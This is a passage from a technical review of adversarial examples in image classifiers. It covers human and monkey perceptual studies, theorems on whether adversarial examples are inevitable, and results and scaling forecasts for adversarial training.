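To look for weaker effects, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so people could not choose between them by the picture's obvious content. The perturbations changed pixels by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

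The most informative experiment used two versions of a picture, perturbed towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". The researchers asked in some rounds which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People's choices tended to change with the question, in the direction the networks predicted, whereas someone who just preferred the sharper picture would have given the same answer to both questions. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted picture an estimated 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

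With changes of two levels, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The comparison is fair because both faced a transferred attack, and it shows that the effect on people is real but very small. People made few errors when naming what was in a single altered photograph, even with changes of 16 levels.

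The effect does not seem to require a network built like the eye or brain. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected the blurring layer was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong benefit from it. Perturbations from two very different network designs both biased people's choices, to 51.5% and 52.5%. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in photographs.

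This supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, because a quirk in one network's weights would be unlikely to push hundreds of people towards the same answer. But a two-point bias doesn't show how much of what the networks respond to is also meaningful to people.

### Images that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used attacks on adversarially trained networks to change what people saw, a much larger effect than a slight preference between two pictures of an omelette. They recruited people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 30. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, would change each number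 by about 20 brightness levels.

At this size, perturbations made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Perturbations made to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the change, had no such effect.

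Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain these answers. People were still harder to fool than robust networks. Fooling a person typically took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling another network trained in the same way.

Most of these pictures are not adversarial examples by the usual definition. If people see an altered dog as a frog, a network that labels it "frog" matches their judgment. The pictures are more like the redrawn digits that exposed excessive invariance than like the panda. But they do show that people, like networks, can be unaffected by random noise of a given size and still be affected by a carefully chosen change of the same size.

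The failure of the ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations seems to conflict with the 2018 experiment, which also used mostly ordinary networks. The results probably differ because Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, and a perturbation that has to fool all ten cannot rely as much on the quirks of any one. In an informal demonstration, an altered picture of a cat looked more like a dog as they attacked more networks. Their perturbations were also larger.

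### Attacks on a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps it recognise objects. For each site, they measured

average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] ÷ σ

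where r is the site's response to a picture and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. A value of 1 means that the attack typically shifts the response by as much as it normally varies from one picture to another.

The researchers could not compute the gradient of a brain, so they trained a network to predict the monkey's responses and attacked the network instead. They showed the monkey each of the resulting pictures for 100 milliseconds, used its responses to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days. Between the second and last days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

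The sites in the monkey's brain were about a tenth as sensitive as the units in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The comparison probably understates the monkey's sensitivity, because the researchers attacked the artificial networks directly but the brain only through an imperfect model.

The perturbations could also reverse a site's apparent preference. A change with a Euclidean length of about 4 was typically enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. At a length of 10, the response exceeded the site's typical response to its most preferred category, although the picture usually still didn't look like it belonged to that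 category.

These results concern individual sites, and the monkey did not have to identify anything. The brain combines signals from many neurons, so an attack that strongly affects one site might leave recognition unchanged. The study weakens the belief that every part of the primate visual system is more robust than the best networks, but it doesn't show that a monkey would mistake one object for another.

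### Whether robust networks see as people do

Since attacks on robust networks affect people so strongly, adversarial training may make networks respond to images more as people do. Other experiments also suggest this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Tal Golan and colleagues built images that an ordinary and a robust network classified differently. People's judgments tended to match the robust network's. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which images designed with robust networks controlled the responses of monkeys' neurons better than images designed with ordinary networks.

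Adversarially trained image classifiers also resemble human perception in how they represent video. A network turns each frame into a point, so a video becomes a path, and researchers can measure how sharply the path turns at each frame. Earlier experiments had found that human perception makes the paths of natural videos straighter than they are in the raw pixels. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found that adversarially trained classifiers usually do this too, while ordinary ones tend to make the paths more curved. Networks trained to resist other kinds of damage did not straighten the paths in the same way.

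Sharing some sensitivities with people doesn't mean drawing the same boundaries between classes. To test the boundaries, Reznik and colleagues took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for images that would divide them. For each pair of networks f and g and each pair of labels A and B, they adjusted the input to an image generator to minimise

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This measure is low only when one network is confident that an image shows, for example, a lion and the other is confident that it shows a race car. The study kept the 1,008 images that divided the networks most sharply within each combination. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

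Each network agreed with people on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about 50% of the time, so the low agreement was not simply due to ambiguous images.

The selection of images explains part of this result. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. In simulations where people judged the images as one of the networks did, that network's score rose to between 85.5% and 87.9%. The result therefore shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people's judgments than the others, and that the search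 could find many confident errors in each.

People might have such errors too, but nobody can search in the same way for images on which people disagree. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This comparison may still favour people somewhat, because the search chose images on which robust networks disagree.

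Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the 17 networks' robustness and their agreement with people. Adversarial training only requires a network's answers to be stable for images very close to the training photographs, and the generated images were not limited to that region. All 17 networks were adversarially trained, so the study does not show whether ordinary networks would have agreed with people more or less.

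In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) did compare the two kinds. They used recordings of about 100 neurons from each of two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two. This gave each picture a score for how boat-like or car-like that monkey's neural response to it was. They calculated similar scores for networks and measured how closely the scores matched from picture to picture.

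The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation between monkeys and networks was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine robust ones, so adversarial training did not improve the match. The robust networks became more like one another, with an average correlation of 0.69. The benchmark of 0.57 is uncertain because it comes from only two monkeys, and the objects may not mean the same to monkeys as to people.

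This result is compatible with the recordings of Guo and colleagues, because a robust network can respond about as strongly to small changes as a monkey's neurons do and still differ from people in which pictures are easy or hard for it to classify. Networks other than robust classifiers also differ from people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), no network's errors on distorted photographs matched people's errors as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

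### What survives of the 2015 correction

Goodfellow was right that people do not make the mistakes that ordinary networks make on the same images, since small perturbations that reverse a network's answer leave an unhurried person's answer almost unchanged. But the perturbations do affect people, contrary to what he claimed, and much of the evidence comes from studies he later co-wrote.

His comparison with optical illusions also set too high a standard for what counts as transfer to people. A perturbation can bias people too slightly for them to notice it in themselves, and perturbations transfer much better from some networks than from others.

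The supposed myth that nobody knows whether the brain makes similar mistakes was therefore closer to the truth than his correction. Researchers still don't know the smallest change that could make an unhurried person see something else. Gaziv and colleagues showed that a change with a Euclidean length of 30 is often enough when people view the image for up to 800 milliseconds. A better attack could only lower that figure, just as it could only lower a model's measured robust accuracy.

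## Whether adversarial examples can be avoided

People may have adversarial examples too, so perhaps every classifier does. Several theorems from 2018 support this view. They depend only on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not on how a network works or was trained.

### Concentration of measure

About half of all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses have at least 5,000 heads. Most of the others come close, since 99% of all sequences have at least 4,884. Changing at most 116 tails to heads, or 1.2% of the tosses, is therefore enough to bring 99% of sequences to at least 5,000 heads. With only 100 tosses, reaching at least 50 heads as reliably takes changing up to about 12% of them.

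In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills half the space is close to almost every point, no matter which points the set contains. This property is called concentration of measure.

Most sequences are also close to much smaller sets. Sequences with at least 5,117 heads are only 1% of the total, but turning over 233 coins moves 99% of sequences into that group. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies this to classifiers, with the mislabeled inputs as the small set. If the inputs come from a space with enough concentration and the classifier mislabels even 1% of them, an attacker can turn almost any input into an error with a relatively small change. When an input has n independent parts, the number of parts the attacker must change grows only in proportion to √n.

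The pixels of a photograph are not independent, however, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images form a concentrated space.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which they knew the correct label of every point. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

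They then searched for errors with a gradient attack that stayed on the sphere, so the correct label could not change. The nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The group proved that errors this close are almost unavoidable for a model that makes any errors at all. If a model mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

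z(μ) ÷ √n

where n is the number of dimensions and z(μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making the errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance. Networks of three very different designs came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed.

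But a perfect classifier exists for this problem, because any sphere with a radius between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes. The researchers also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary that lies between the spheres in every direction, so it has no adversarial examples. With one million, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points. A typical point lies partly along every axis, so the errors in the axis lengths cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards the axes with the worst errors.

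The researchers also started a network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training can therefore create adversarial examples even when the network has already found a robust solution.

Networks that classify handwritten digits are further from the theoretical limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits, yet the average Euclidean distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not prevent a network with about the same error rate from being roughly five times as robust.

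### A theorem about every classifier

The theorems above apply only to classifiers that make mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect ones too. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and considered any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier already mislabels it, or that a change of Euclidean length ε can alter its label, is at least

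1 − U · exp(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the images of the class are packed. It is the highest density they reach anywhere, compared with images spread evenly over the cube, for which U is 1. (The printed theorem has a mistake in the exponent, which Goradel and colleagues corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π) is about 0.043, and dividing it by 2π gives 0.007, so the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula does not contain the number of pixels, so a change of length 1 is enough however large the image is. The diagonal of the cube, by contrast, is 55 long for CIFAR-10 images and 388 long for typical ImageNet images.

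The proof uses concentration of measure. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes, so almost every point in the cube lies within ε of that half. The points that are safe from attack fill a volume of at most exp(−πε²) ÷ (2πε), so for a class with density U, the fraction of images that are safe is at most U times this bound.

This is the strongest form of the inevitability argument, but its definition of an adversarial example is broad enough to include cases where the classifier is right. When a perfect classifier changes its answer, the correct label has changed too. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for the most common kind of attack, because at a max-norm budget of 8/255 its formula gives a negative number even when U is 1.

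*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. A network can therefore be vulnerable before any training, but the proof doesn't establish whether training can remove the vulnerability.

### Errors in noise

Theorems about spheres and cubes may not describe photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for the same relationship in real image networks. Noise as small as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a label, but much stronger noise sometimes does. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate in strong noise fixes the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

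distance = σ · z(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel and μ is the error rate. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength typically has a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than the typical noisy point.

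Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images fell close to the line expected for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer to the original images than we should expect from how often the networks make mistakes in noise.

The match is only rough for individual pictures. In one test, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label could use whichever of the other 999 classes was closest, and it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles.

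For images that are already noisy, a theorem shows that, whatever the classifier, at least half of the noisy versions of an image lie within σ · z(μ) of an error. Making noisy images harder to attack beyond that point therefore requires the classifier to make fewer errors on them, which is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

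The theorem doesn't set a limit for clean images, though. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did not make fewer errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this exception to the network's decision boundary, which is far from flat.

### Why the theorems may not apply to photographs

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers any way of dividing images into classes, including a person's. If photographs were spread out enough for the theorem to apply to tiny changes, those changes would also alter the labels people give. People's labels mostly stay the same, which suggests that photographs are not that spread out, although nobody has been able to search for the tiny changes most likely to fool people.

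Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, cite human vision as a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are inevitable. They first proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A robust classifier must keep a class's images away from the edge of the region it assigns to that class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions removes all but about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

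Tiny regions are not enough, because two classes could occupy the same one, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a fraction δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of the class's images lie within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of Euclidean length ε. It essentially gives every point within ε of a region that region's label.

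This does not contradict Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, because U is enormous when a class occupies a tiny volume. Suppose the images of a CIFAR-10 class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values. Their volume would be at most 1/2³⁰⁷², so U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for ε below 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise.

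Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. A network might need an impractical amount of data or computation to learn it.

### Larger images are easier to attack

Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images meet the first of these conditions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. For the AI-made pictures, the task was to identify the generator. They shrank each picture to several sizes to change the number of pixels while keeping the content the same.

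To estimate the volume of a class, they drew a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They expressed the volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values, so a larger λ means a more localised class. The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and it also rose for the other two collections. Even at 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee until the attacker changes a typical pixel by about half the full range of brightness.

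The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers made dozens of altered copies of each original image, such as rotated or filtered versions, to have enough for the calculation. At the largest size, they still had little more than one image per dimension, so the box may have missed much of the natural variation and come out too small. Some of the rise in λ may therefore be an artefact, but the bound would be uninformative even if λ were far smaller.

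Goradel and colleagues found that larger images are easier to attack, whereas they should be safer if localisation were all that mattered. At each image size, they trained 16 networks for each collection, including adversarially trained ones, and measured how much an attacker had to change images to fool the most robust network on 90% of those it normally got right. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. For food, the typical change per pixel fell from 4.5 brightness levels to 1.9.

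Whether the attack became easier depends on how the change is measured, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. For food, the Euclidean length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, or about 2.6-fold. It would have risen 6.25-fold if the attacker had needed to change each pixel as much as in the smaller images, so the attack became easier relative to the size of the image.

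Shafahi and colleagues had seen something similar when they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't change the best possible robustness, apart from the larger scale. But ordinary networks became easier to fool, while adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability in this case therefore came from the training, not the geometry of the data.

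Goradel and colleagues shrank real photographs instead, so their larger versions contain detail that the smaller ones lack. Networks may rely on that detail, which would fit the large effect for the AI-generated pictures, where the clues to the right answer are faint. Having few training examples may also matter more at higher resolution, since the food collection had only 500 images per class at every size. The study doesn't separate these causes. It tested whether each class occupies a small region but not whether the regions are far enough apart, so it doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for these images.

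### What adversarial training has achieved

No theorem rules out robust classifiers for photographs, so the best evidence about what is possible comes from attempts to build them. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 46% in 2017 to 71% by early 2024, and Bunzel later found 75.28% on RobustBench. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the highest robust accuracy was 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images. Reznik and colleagues showed people images from robust networks, one of which had almost the same accuracy on a sample of 1,000 photographs, with 62.3% under attack and 79.7% on clean images.

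The leaderboard entries that Bunzel surveyed end in 2024, so they may miss more recent gains. Some scores may also be too high, because the leaderboard's standard attacks can overestimate a defence's robustness. *RobustBench*, the paper by the leaderboard's organisers, therefore invites researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

Training a robust network with little compute is still difficult. The fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* originally failed in half of its runs. An added safeguard prevented the failure in all four test runs. A slower method still did better, but it used several times as much compute.

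### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that making a network robust sometimes requires making it less accurate on clean images. In their example, one clue to the correct label is right 95% of the time and is hard to alter. The other clues are each weak, but together they identify the label almost perfectly, and a small perturbation can reverse them all. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data in this example has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

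Ford and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the theorems that link robustness to a low error rate, although the two seem to conflict. The theorems set an upper limit on robustness for a given error rate, but networks may be well below it, as Gilmer and colleagues found on MNIST. A network below this limit can become more robust while making more mistakes on clean images.

Others have disputed whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness applies to real photographs. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that images from different classes in standard collections differ by more than twice the usual limit on an adversarial change, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. But images outside these collections may be closer together, like the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand.

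In practice, making networks robust has had a large downside. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with both the best undefended network on record and an undefended network of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100, one of his four benchmarks, is a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Points below the best undefended network | Points below a similar undefended network |
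|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers scores, because the best undefended networks often have newer designs or more training data. The estimate is still imprecise, because Bunzel took the undefended scores from other publications, where the training differed in other ways besides the use of attacks, and about half of the matches were to a related design rather than the same one.

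The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the first row average 93.65% on clean images, about six points above the average for all 98 networks. The ten most robust ImageNet networks are also above average on clean images. Better methods have therefore improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, even though adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy with the methods available at any given time.

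Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some kinds of degraded pictures as well as on clean ones. In Ford and colleagues' tests, it made a CIFAR-10 network better at recognising blurred and noisy pictures but worse at foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe loss of contrast, the network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

### How far more computing could go

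Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further adversarial training can go with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which other networks had generated. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images. More realistic training images lower B and E.

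The researchers used the formula to choose an efficient balance of network size and data, and trained a network that reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. Training used 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ calculations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, a billion times as many. The researchers estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

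The group's small human study points to the same limit. About a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, so a network that agreed with people on every image would score about 90%. Today's record of 75% is therefore about 15 points below the best achievable score, rather than 25.

The two estimates of 90% may match partly by chance, because the forecast extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The human figure may also change as networks improve, because attacks on more robust networks tend to affect people more. If so, future attacks could make more of the original labels wrong.

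The forecast also assumes that researchers keep using much the same training method. Progress has been slow so far, as the study warned, with the record rising by only a little over one point since then. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training, better network designs, and attacks that produce only images whose original label still fits.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for adversarial examples lead to different expectations about what would remove them:

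| Explanation | What should help | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too much linearity | More non-linear networks | Networks that curve sharply near images are no safer, while networks that are nearly flat there are |
| Overfitting or too little data | More data | Extra images raise robust accuracy, but the gains become very expensive |
| A boundary too close to the data | A different training rule | Adversarial training helps a great deal but leaves many errors |
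| Useful non-robust features | Giving up those features, at a cost in clean accuracy | Robust networks are usually less accurate on clean images, but the best have improved on both measures |
| Superposition | Fewer features, or more dimensions to store them in | Widening one late layer hardly helped, and nobody has reduced superposition throughout a large network |
| Classes that differ from people's | Classes with far fewer dimensions | More robust networks have them, but nobody has reduced the dimension directly to test its effect |
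| Concentration of measure | Only the removal of nearly all errors, or nothing at all | Photographs do not appear to meet the theorems' assumptions |

How much clean accuracy a network loses when it is made robust could help to decide between two of these explanations. If the boundary is in the wrong place, a better training rule could move it without reducing accuracy, as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, where a robust network is just as accurate as a fragile one. If networks depend on real but fragile patterns, they have to give up information to resist attacks, and should lose some accuracy however much data they are trained on.

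Current results do not settle whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy, because a shortage of data can also reduce it. Robust networks may need many more examples to learn the same classes, so training them on too few would lower their accuracy even if no trade-off existed in principle. A more informative experiment would train ordinary and robust networks of the same design on the same, increasingly large sets of images. If the gap in clean accuracy closed, that would be evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. If the gap levelled off well above zero, fragile patterns would be a more likely cause, provided that the robust networks were large enough and the attacks had not changed the correct labels.
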